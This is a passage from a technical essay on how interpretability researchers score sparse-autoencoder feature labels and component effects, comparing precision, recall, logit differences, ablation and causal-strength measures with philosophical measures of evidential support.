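| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
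| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy, (1 + S)/2 | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Inverse balanced accuracy, (1 + N)/2 | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100% | Fail |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
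| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fail |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random sample | 80.0% | 59.8% | Fail |

The "inverse" scores treat the concept as the ground truth and the activation as the prediction, while the ordinary versions do the opposite. Ma and colleagues' ROC-AUC, for example, is an inverse AUC.

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. If a concept occurs in one input in a thousand, doubling the number of inputs labelled with it adds only one mistake per thousand inputs, which barely changes accuracy. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC all passed the extra labels test when the simulated neurons fired on a tenth or about half of inputs, but all failed when they fired on one in a thousand. SAE training makes features fire rarely, so the difficult case is typical. Random extra labels are a fair stand-in for realistic mistakes, since replacing a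 concept with a real broader category gave nearly the same results.

Correlation works on an ordinary random sample but fails when half of the sample consists of the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. Several well-known studies of language models sampled this way to save money. Few of the random inputs in the other half contain a rare concept, so the sample is unlikely to show when the unit fails to activate on that concept.

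Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score picks out the right label in cases where that label is known, mostly for neurons in a network's final layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0, correlation reached 0.877, cosine similarity 0.867, AUPRC 0.841 and F1 0.814. Precision reached only 0.672, but inverse balanced accuracy, which fails the missing labels test, reached 0.809, almost the same as F1. Failing a check therefore counts less against a score in practice than the pass-fail table suggests, at least for final-layer neurons, which may not resemble SAE features.

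### The checks and the philosophers' conditions

Like logicality and continuity, the two checks can rule out measures. We can apply them to the eight measures of support using a feature that fires in exactly the 1% of texts that contain a concept.

| Measure | Correct label | Label missing from half of the cases | Label on twice as many texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0.980 |
| S | 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
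| C | 0.0099 | 0.0050 | 0.0098 |
| L | Infinite | 7.64 | Infinite |
| Z | 1 | 0.497 | 1 |
| R | 6.64 | 6.64 | 5.64 |
| M | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.490 |
| N | 1 | 0.995 | 0.500 |
| Phi | 1 | 0.705 | 0.704 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

L and Z do not change when a label is too broad, and R and M do not change when it is too narrow. D, S and N drop in both cases, but one of the two drops shrinks toward zero as the concept gets rarer. C also drops in both cases, but both drops shrink in the same way. So each of the eight measures fails at least one check when the concept is rare enough.

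F1 passes both checks, even though it isn't a measure of support. The checks miss its defect because they only damage a correct label. They don't test unrelated features, for which F1 has no fixed value. Phi, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, passes both checks and is also zero for unrelated features. But it violates conditions that many philosophers accept. Its value stays the same when e and h are swapped, and the example of the jack and the face card counts against this symmetry. Phi can also rank a less precise feature above a more precise one.

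Logicality conflicts with the extra labels test for the same reason that it conflicts with continuity. The feature's firing proves both the correct label and any broader one, so logicality requires maximum support for both, while the test requires less support for the broader one. D scores the correct label higher, as continuity requires, but the difference is small (0.99 versus 0.98).

The checks also require the score to drop by a minimum amount, so they are not purely ordinal. N scores the correct label 1 and the narrow one 0.995, which is too small a drop to pass, but a version of N that kept the same ranking and stretched the top of the scale would pass. The minimum is still sensible in practice, because errors in judging fit could easily hide a difference of 0.005.

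A label should describe what a neuron responds to, so "animal" is a bad label for a neuron that fires only on pets, even though each firing proves that an animal is present. The checks are therefore the better guide for scoring labels, and phi or ordinary correlation has the strongest case among the scores considered here.

### What the usual scores can detect

SAEBench's automated interpretability score is the judge's accuracy. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) calls it "average precision" but gives the formula for accuracy. Ten of the 14 passages are random, and few features fire on random text, so a judge that always answered "does not fire" would score about 71%.

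The score behaves mostly like precision. Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of texts. If the label fits only half of the texts on which the feature fires, the judge will get about two of the four firing passages wrong, and the score will drop by 14 percentage points. If instead the feature misses half of the texts that contain the concept, the judge will err only when one of the missed texts is among the ten random passages. This happens in about one test in twenty, so it lowers the score by 0.4 points on average. The random passages lower the score of a label like "English text", but have little effect on a label that is too broad by a factor of two.

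*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters labels with a judge that sees only passages on which the feature fires. The judge also rates how specific the label is, but it bases that rating on the same passages, so this too is a precision-type check. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds as many as 50 harder passages per feature, in which the feature is silent but a similar one fires. These passages are much more likely than random text to contain the labelled concept, and so to show that the label is broader than what the feature responds to.

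### Features that stay silent

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure recall without a label. They give a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and ask the model to write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that also activate it.

In a million-feature SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the texts imitating their real examples, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24. Poor imitations don't seem to explain the failures. People compared the feature's real examples with 62 texts that had failed to activate it and judged 79% indistinguishable, compared with 83% for passages that did activate it.

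The 6% figure probably understates the problem. The team left out rare features and those that stopped firing when it shortened their passages, which removed 79% of the features in SAEs of this size. Sensitivity also measures recall only for the narrowest reasonable concept, because the generated texts closely imitate the original passages. A feature for requests to build bombs could have perfect sensitivity but low recall for the label "harmful requests". Automatic labels do seem too broad in this way, since adding them to the prompt in early trials made the generated texts less likely to activate the feature.

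One known cause of low recall is feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified it by studying how SAEs represent the first letter of a word. In one SAE, a feature fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". Another feature fires on "short" and also encodes that the word begins with S.

SAE training rewards this arrangement. Every "short" begins with S, so if the "short" feature also carries the S information, the SAE can rebuild the activations equally well with one active feature instead of two. The team reproduced the effect in a small artificial example, where a general concept occurred in 25% of cases and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. After training, the SAE's general feature fired only when the general concept occurred without the specific one. Its precision was perfect, but by our calculation its recall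 was 80%.

A precision-type score can't detect this, because every firing fits the label. Kim and colleagues similarly point out that when features divide a concept arbitrarily, each one looks fine on its own.

SAEBench tests for absorption by training a separate classifier to find the direction in the model's activations that represents a word's first letter. It then calculates how much of that signal comes from other features when the main first-letter features fall short, and averages this share over all the words that the classifier gets right. This is a recall-type score, but it covers only first letters, for which the correct answers are known. A good score can also be misleading. In a test release of the benchmark, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) found little absorption in the standard SAE design, but after they improved the training, the same design had the most. They think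 many features in the earlier SAEs were dead, meaning that they never fired.

### Claims about labels that change with the score

Karvonen and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores generally rise as an SAE grows from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, but larger SAEs do worse on recall-type scores. Absorption increased with size in all seven designs, though only slightly in Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow features together. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and that it also fell in Matryoshka SAEs.

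The best number of active features per token also depends on the score. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few active features tend to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, and SAEs with many tend to have the reverse. F1 was highest in between, at around 25 to 100 active features, depending on the layer.

Comparisons between designs are less clear. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs using four label scores. In a small model, Matryoshka and standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on one score, and by 0.01 in the opposite direction on another. The choice of test passages mattered more than the design. One score measures how well a judge can tell strongly activating passages from random ones, and only 7% to 18% of its variation across repeated random draws came from stable differences between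 features. For three of the four scores, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. The averages were fairly stable, so even with the same scoring formula, a claim about an SAE's average score is much more reliable than a list of its most interpretable features.

If a feature is labeled "deception", high precision supports the claim that its firing is a sign of deception in the text. It doesn't support the claim that this is the model's deception feature, or that there was no deception when the feature was silent. Those claims need evidence about recall, and often a group of features instead of one. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports such evidence for an agent trained on tasks with known rules. For each concept, it groups the features whose precision exceeds a threshold and measures how often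 at least one of them fires when the concept is present, using thresholds from 30% to 98%. A group can recover cases that a single feature misses, but its precision can be lower than that of any member if the features fire correctly on the same cases and raise false alarms on different ones.

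## Scoring a feature's effect on an output

Researchers measure a feature's effect on what the model writes by changing the feature's activity and recording how the output changes. The usual formulas for the size of that change closely resemble the measures of evidential support.

### From an intervention to a score

A model should continue the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Scoring a feature's effect on that answer takes four steps.

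1. Choose an output, here the token "Paris".
2. Choose a scale for it, such as its probability or the logarithm of its probability.
3. Run the model normally, then run it again with the feature removed. Researchers call the removal ablation.
4. Subtract the second value from the first.

Activation patching is a variant that uses two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored value from the clean run. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that component matters for the answer.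 The component can be a feature, a neuron, an attention head (which moves information from one token to another) or a whole layer.

Both methods need a separate run for every component. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, point out that this makes ablating every active feature expensive even in small models. Attribution patching replaces the extra runs with an estimate, for which *Conversations* (2025) gives the formula:

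score ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient.

A single backward pass on the corrupted run gives the gradients for all components. To estimate the effect of ablating a feature to zero, a researcher multiplies its activity by its gradient in the normal run.

The gradient estimate is accurate only if the output changes at a constant rate as the feature is removed, which depends partly on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose a feature adds 6 to the log odds of an answer that the model gives with a probability of 99.3%. (Logarithms are natural from here on.) Without the feature, the log odds would fall from 5 to −1 and the probability to 26.9%, a drop of 72 percentage points. On the log odds scale, the gradient estimate is exactly 6. On the probability scale, it is only 4 percentage points, because near 100% a small change in the log odds barely changes the probability.

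Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for such experiments, used each method to select 70% of a model's neurons, then set the rest to zero. The model kept 24% of its preference for the right answer with the neurons selected by integrated gradients, but preferred the wrong answer with those selected by the simple gradient. The toolkit reports negative scores because a minimum score of zero would hide such a reversal.

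### Each scale has the form of a measure of support

Let p1 be the probability of the output in the normal model and p0 its probability after ablation.

| Scale | Effect score | Measure with the same form |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | p1 − p0 | D |
| Log probability | log p1 − log p0 | R |
| Log odds | log[p1/(1 − p1)] − log[p0/(1 − p0)] | L |

The prior is the output's probability in the ablated model, and the posterior is its probability in the normal model. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) used these same three formulas to score inputs.

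The match is only in form, because a real prior averages over cases where the feature is active and cases where it is inactive, while ablation to zero makes it inactive every time. The first score therefore resembles S, which compares P(h|e) with P(h|not-e), as much as it resembles D. It resembles D more closely if the feature's activity is replaced with its average instead of zero.

Some researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which covers every possible next token instead of one chosen output. For each token, they compute R, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the normal model to its probability in the ablated model. They then average these values, weighting each token by its probability in the normal model. This suits a researcher who has no particular output in mind. The KL divergence is never negative, though, so it measures the size of a feature's effect but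 not its direction.

### When the scale can change a ranking

If an output's log odds change at rate g as a feature's activity increases, then by the chain rule its log probability changes at rate (1 − p)g and its probability at rate p(1 − p)g, where p is the output's current probability.

On a single prompt, p is the same for every feature, because the researcher takes all the gradients from the same run. Switching from log odds to probability therefore multiplies every feature's score by the same positive number, p(1 − p). The gradient scores on the three scales are proportional, so they rank the features in the same order.

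Exact ablation scores are not proportional, but for one prompt and one output they also give the same order. The normal model's probability, p1, is fixed, so all three scores rise as p0 falls. The order can change only if the researcher ranks by absolute value. Suppose an answer has a probability of 3% on a corrupted prompt, and patching one component raises this to 8%, while patching another lowers it to 0.1%. The first patch has the larger effect on the probability (5 percentage points against 2.9), but the second has the larger effect on the log odds (3.43 against 1.03).

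But researchers usually average over many prompts, and p varies between them. Suppose feature A adds 1 to the log odds of a harmful answer on a prompt where the answer's probability is 0.5, and feature B adds 2 on a prompt where it is 0.01.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before and after | 0.5 to 0.731 | 0.01 to 0.069 | |
| Change in probability | 0.231 | 0.059 | A |
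| Change in log probability | 0.38 | 1.94 | B |
| Change in log odds | 1 | 2 | B |

If each feature does nothing on the other prompt, averaging over the two prompts halves all these changes and leaves the disagreement in place. The chain rule explains why. An average of gradient scores on any of the three scales is a weighted average of the effects on the log odds, with these weights:

| Probability of the output on the prompt | Weight on the probability scale | Weight on the log probability scale | Weight on the log odds scale |
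|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |

On the probability scale, a prompt where the output's probability is 50% counts about 25 times as much as one where it is 1% or 99%. The log probability scale gives little weight only to prompts where the output is almost certain. The log odds scale gives all prompts equal weight.

Each of these scales has its uses. The average change in probability is the change in how often the model produces the output, so an auditor who wants to know how many harmful answers a feature accounts for should use probability. But an auditor looking for features that push towards a harmful answer the model still rarely gives could overlook B if they used probability. If one feature adds more to the log odds than another on every prompt, it ranks higher on all three scales, so the choice between them doesn't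 matter.

### Comparing two outputs

A language model calculates a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities by making each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A feature's effect on this difference has the form of L, with a specific rival in place of not-h. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommended this contrast for explanations.

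Much of the research uses the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Zhang and Nanda argue that a hypothetical attention head that raises the logits of all names equally should not count as part of the mechanism for this task. Using the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" as the measure excludes such a head, because raising both logits equally doesn't change the difference.

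The next table compares such a component with one that favours only the right name. Before either acts, "Mary" has a probability of 30%, "John" 10%, and all other tokens together 60%.

| | Adds 1 to the logits of both names | Adds 0.5 to the logit of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the probability of "Mary" | 0.183 | 0.114 |
| Change in the log odds of "Mary" | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Change in the logit difference | 0 | 0.50 |

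The ranking reverses even though there is only one prompt. The proportionality result doesn't apply because the first two rows compare "Mary" with every other token, while the last compares it only with "John". The first component is relevant to why the model wrote a name at all, but only the second is relevant to why it wrote "Mary" instead of "John".

In activation patching, the corrupted prompt usually determines the rival answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that replacing a name in an indirect object identification (IOI) sentence with a random one changes the task to choosing the right name over a random name.

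When a question has more than two possible answers, researchers have to decide what to compare the right one with. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions with four options and compares the change in the right answer's logit with the change in the average logit of all four. Some components help by lowering the logits of wrong answers, and measuring only the right answer's logit would miss them.

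In other tasks, many tokens are acceptable. For example, if a sentence states the year a war began, any later year can complete it. Researchers then often add up the probabilities of the acceptable tokens and subtract those of the unacceptable ones. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports this probability difference alongside the logit difference, partly because it always lies between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to compare across prompts. But a change in the probability difference is one D minus another, so it is again small when all these outputs are rare.

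### What researchers found when they changed the metric

Zhang and Nanda compared scales for measuring effects on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had identified the attention heads that the model uses for this task, including two negative heads, which lower the logit of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. They detected both negative heads with the logit difference and with KL divergence, but only one with probability. For three other kinds of head, probability and the logit difference gave the same number of detections.

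The probability scale limited the missed head's score because a probability can't fall below zero. On the corrupted prompts, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the prompt with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer dropped to 0.0005, and they could detect neither head by probability but still found both by logit difference.

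Their second experiment examined where GPT-2 XL, a larger version, retrieves facts. They used 145 pairs of prompts and patched five neighbouring layers at a time. They first corrupted the prompts by adding random noise to the name of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". The total effect of patching at the subject's last token was then 1.74 times the total effect at its middle tokens when measured with probability, but only 0.77 times when measured with the logit difference, so the position that mattered more depended on the scale. When they replaced the subject with another one instead, the last token mattered more on both scales, by a factor of 4.33 with probability but only 1.22 with the logit difference.

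Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference, and many later studies have used it. Their argument against probability is strong when a researcher is looking for components that work against an already unlikely answer, because probability can miss them. The log odds of the right name would avoid that problem too, so the reason to prefer the logit difference over log odds is to exclude components that raise the logit of every name.

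Researchers also score whole circuits, which are sets of components and connections thought to account for most of a model's performance on a task. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the full model's performance remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The original IOI study reported that its circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable procedures and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. Much of this variation came from what they ablated and what they replaced it with, but some came from how they calculated the score.

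The original team had averaged the logit differences over all prompts before calculating a percentage. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The first procedure gives 2/2.25, or 89%. The second averages 75% and 200%, which gives 138%. A prompt on which the full model barely prefers the right answer can dominate the second average, which probably explains why some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no best circuit for a set of prompts until someone specifies both the ablation method and the metric.

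Mueller and colleagues tried to standardise these choices. Their benchmark has four tasks, including IOI and arithmetic, and uses four language models with up to 8 billion parameters, as well as a small model whose circuit they know because they built it in. They define faithfulness as

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)],

where m is the logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. Like Z, this divides a change by the change that was available. But f can exceed 1, because the full model's performance is not an upper limit.

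Mueller and colleagues chose the logit difference on Zhang and Nanda's advice, while conceding that "No choice of m is perfect." They also found that some researchers had been using faithfulness to find the components that improve performance, and others to find every component with a strong effect, helpful or harmful. The benchmark therefore has two scores, each combining results for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The first is the area under the curve of f, so a circuit that outperforms the full model raises it. The second is the area between that curve and 1, so the same circuit makes it worse. An auditor who wants to know which features restrain a harmful behaviour needs something like the second score, because those features have a negative effect on the behaviour.

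Gradient-based attribution was among the best methods for finding circuits on this benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported that entrants in a competition based on the benchmark also did well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that even exact scores, computed without the gradient approximation, varied from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. If a researcher averages such scores over a limited number of prompts and then applies a cutoff, small fluctuations can produce different circuits.

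*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports the largest comparison, which tests whether two competent analysts would describe the same model in the same way, as regulators might expect. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. Mahale then converted each circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen statements differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common in the late layers.

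Using the same evaluation metric throughout reduced disagreement to 59.4%, while standardising any other single setting left it above 70%. But the four metrics differed in more than scale. They were logit difference, KL divergence, comprehensiveness (usually how much performance falls without the circuit) and sufficiency (usually how much remains with the circuit alone). Comprehensiveness also supplied 52% of the usable circuits, because most combinations failed to reach the required threshold under the other metrics. We therefore can't determine from this result how much disagreement comes from scale alone. Disagreement fell to 27.1% when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements.

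The choice of measure does not always change a study's conclusions. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) used logit differences for tasks with single-token answers and probability differences for the rest, then repeated some experiments with KL divergence and reached qualitatively similar conclusions. However, KL divergence was infinite for one model because the computer had rounded tiny probabilities to zero.

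Different circuits can also do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the prompt, using tokens that ranged from rare to common and five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits had different connections, but those found only with rare tokens, for example, also helped with common ones. In every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Mahale looked for such equivalence among the GPT-2 circuits and found almost no agreement in what they did. The findings are compatible because Makou and colleagues varied the tokens and kept the discovery method fixed, while Mahale varied the method.

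These experiments scored attention heads, layers, or the connections between components. They show that changing the metric can change which components a researcher reports, but they do not show how often this happens with SAE features.

### Attribution graphs

The best-known effect scores for features come from attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one for a single prompt. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features predict the outputs of some of the model's layers from their inputs. The graph connects the tokens of the prompt to the active features, the features to one another, and all of these to the possible next tokens. It also has "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to predict. The weight of a connection from a feature is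 the feature's activity multiplied by a number that is fixed for that prompt.

The connections to the output use the logit scale. Ameisen and colleagues include only enough next tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. In their cases, fewer than three were usually enough.

Ameisen and colleagues chose this setup because it makes direct effects linear. They hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and the factors that rescale the activations, so each feature adds a definite amount to the features and logits that follow it. Contributions to a probability would not add up this way, because the increase caused by one feature depends on how probable the others have already made the output. They describe even the best methods for dividing credit in a nonlinear system, including Shapley values, as "somewhat fraught".

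A feature can still have a positive logit score without explaining what the researcher wants to explain. In one example, a small model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" (65% probability). Some features in the graph represent "say a sport" and raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. Others relate to basketball and raise its logit while lowering football's. Both groups have positive scores for "basketball", but only the second helps to explain why the model predicts it rather than football.

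A complete graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it using a second score, called influence. They divide the absolute value of each connection by the sum of the absolute values of all connections into the same node. They then multiply these shares along every path from a feature to an output, add up the products, and weight each output by its probability. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence. Because the absolute values discard the sign, a feature that suppresses the answer can have as much influence as one that promotes it. Influence is also built from shares, so it doesn't measure how far the answer's probability would fall if someone removed the feature.

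To test influence, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence from the normal output. Influence predicted the divergence better than a feature's direct connection to the logit did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity did. This is some evidence that the pruning doesn't depend heavily on the choice of scale, although 20 prompts is a small sample and the test covers only the size of an effect.

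Because the attention patterns are fixed, the scores also leave out any effect a feature has by changing them. When a model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how it identified the right option, because that step depended on attention. A later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extends the method to break down attention as well.

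An overview by Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen reports that several groups have rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The library in Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* keeps the same default outputs, but users can replace them with any function of the logits, including the difference between two tokens' logits. In the Michael Jordan example, subtracting the logit of "football" from that of "basketball" would cancel the credit that the "say a sport" features get for promoting both sports equally.

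## Features that predict an output and features that cause it

A drop in a barometer's mercury predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. Low air pressure causes both, and nobody could bring on rain by pushing the mercury down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* uses this example to show how a regular connection between two events can be causally spurious. A feature and an output can likewise share a cause. The feature will then score well on every confirmation measure, but ablating it won't change the output.

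### Conditioning and intervening

A confirmation measure conditions on the feature, comparing how often the output occurs in transcripts where the feature fired and in transcripts where it didn't. An ablation score depends on an intervention, in which a researcher changes the feature but nothing before it. Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes the two. P(h|e) is the probability of the output when the feature happens to fire, and P(h|do(e)) is its probability when someone makes the feature fire. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) writes ablation to zero as a "do" operation.

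Suppose that some prompts in a set of 10,000 invented transcripts include an instruction to deceive. The instruction activates a feature and also makes the model lie, but the feature doesn't help cause the lie.

| | Told to deceive | Not told to | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Feature fires | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Model lies | 800 | 90 | 890 |
| Both | 720 | 1 | 721 |

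When the feature fires, the probability of a lie rises from 8.9% to 72.1%, so all eight measures are positive. But if a researcher ablates the feature, the model will still lie in 890 transcripts.

Now suppose that the last column is the same, but the feature causes the lies and no other factor influences both the feature and the lies. Ablating the feature would then reduce the rate of lying across all transcripts to the rate in those where the feature is inactive, which is 169 in 9,000, so about 188 lies would remain. The four counts are identical in the two cases, so any formula that uses only these counts, including the eight measures, gives the same value for both.

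An auditor could find the problem without an intervention, but only if they knew to divide the transcripts by whether the prompt tells the model to deceive. The model lies 80% of the time with that instruction and 1% of the time without it, whether or not the feature fires.

A feature can also affect an output without predicting it. If a feature fires in every transcript, its firing can't raise the probability of anything, so D and R are zero, but removing the feature might still change every answer.

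### When a backup hides the effect

Ablation can miss a component's causal role, because the model can compensate for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-documented case in GPT-2 small. In the IOI task, three attention heads called name movers help produce the correct name, whose logit normally exceeds the wrong name's by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

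A low ablation score can mean that a component does nothing, or that another component takes over its function when it is removed. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup component can get the same score as an irrelevant one under any method that scores components one at a time in the intact model.

Their method, CoAx, removes each candidate head first from the intact model and then from a model that has already lost the name movers, and measures the effect each time. The candidates whose effect grows most are the most likely backups. This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best ranking that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When the team replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The method therefore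 finds the backups of a particular mechanism, but an analyst has to specify that mechanism in advance. The main experiments concern attention heads, so they don't show how often SAE features have backups.

Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, discusses a similar case in which an assassin poisons a king's wine and a second assassin is ready to shoot the king if he doesn't drink it. The poison kills the king, yet it makes almost no difference to whether he dies. An ablation score near zero is correct in the same sense, because it measures whether the output would change without the feature, not whether the feature produced the output.

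### Measures of causal strength

Researchers who intervene on a feature instead of only observing it still have to choose a formula for the strength of its effect. Fitelson and Hitchcock (2011), in *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength*, surveyed the proposals and noted the parallel with Fitelson's earlier work on confirmation. If p1 is the probability of the output when a researcher switches the feature on, and p0 is its probability when the researcher switches it off, the formulas have the same form as the familiar measures of support. The last three columns give their values for three invented features, using natural logarithms.

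| Causal measure | Formula | Same form as | From 0.10 to 0.40 | From 0.90 to 0.99 | From 0.001 to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eells's difference | p1 − p0 | D | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.019 |
| Lewis's ratio | p1/p0 | R | 4.0 | 1.1 | 20 |
| Cheng's causal power | (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) | Z | 0.333 | 0.900 | 0.019 |
| Change in log odds | log[p1/(1 − p1)] − log[p0/(1 − p0)] | L | 1.79 | 2.40 | 3.01 |

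The difference ranks the first feature highest, causal power the second, and the other two measures the third. So the ranking again depends on the choice of measure, even when every number comes from a perfect experiment. Sprenger's list omits the change in log odds but includes a measure by Good, log[(1 − p0)/(1 − p1)], which ranks causes in the same order as Cheng's causal power. Adding Good's measure to the logarithm of Lewis's ratio gives the change in log odds.

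Measures of causal strength agree on the order of features if a researcher ablates the features one at a time and records how often one output occurs in one set of prompts. Only p0 varies in this case, as with ablation scores for a single prompt. Sprenger allows no measure of causal strength to rise when p0 rises, so no acceptable measure can reverse the order. The choice of measure matters when the outputs differ, or when the researcher compares features by switching them on, because p1 then varies too.

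Sprenger argues for the difference measure, p1 − p0, and shows which principle leads to which measure. One principle, separability of effects, is the causal version of the disjunction principle that singles out D, and it also leads to a difference measure.

A second principle is that if a feature affects the output only through one intermediate step, the strength of the whole chain should be the product of the strengths of its two links. Suppose the feature raises the probability of the intermediate step from 0.2 to 0.7, and that step raises the probability of the output from 0.1 to 0.5. The differences are 0.5 and 0.4. Over the whole chain, the probability of the output rises from 0.18 to 0.38, a difference of 0.20, which equals 0.5 × 0.4. The ratios of the two links are 3.5 and 5, which multiply to 17.5, but the ratio for the whole chain is about 2.1.

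Ratio measures of causal strength face the same objection as ratio measures of evidential support. Suppose a painkiller relieves headaches and has no effect on cholesterol. According to Lewis's ratio, it is just as strong a cause of "less headache and lower cholesterol" as of "less headache", and Sprenger worries that a doctor might prescribe it for cholesterol. A version of Cheng's measure has the same fault when a cause prevents an effect, as Z does when evidence is unfavourable.

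Sprenger must also decide what to compare p1 with. The philosopher Patrick Suppes subtracted the overall probability of the effect from it, as D does. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) treats this measure and Eells's difference as equally valid. Sprenger objects that Suppes's measure depends on how many cases the experimenter assigns to each group. With 100 treated patients and 50 untreated ones, it can't exceed 1/3, but with those numbers reversed it can reach 2/3. Likewise, a feature's causal strength shouldn't depend on how many runs a researcher chose to ablate it in.

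These arguments support the difference as a good default for measuring how much an intervention would change the frequency of an output, which is all that Sprenger claims for it. They don't settle which scale is best for finding components. The chain principle applies when there is a single path from cause to effect, but a language model has many parallel paths, and Sprenger leaves networks with several paths to future work. The difference also gives little weight to an effect on a rare output, which is why Zhang and Nanda preferred logits when searching for components that suppress an answer.

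### What replaces the feature

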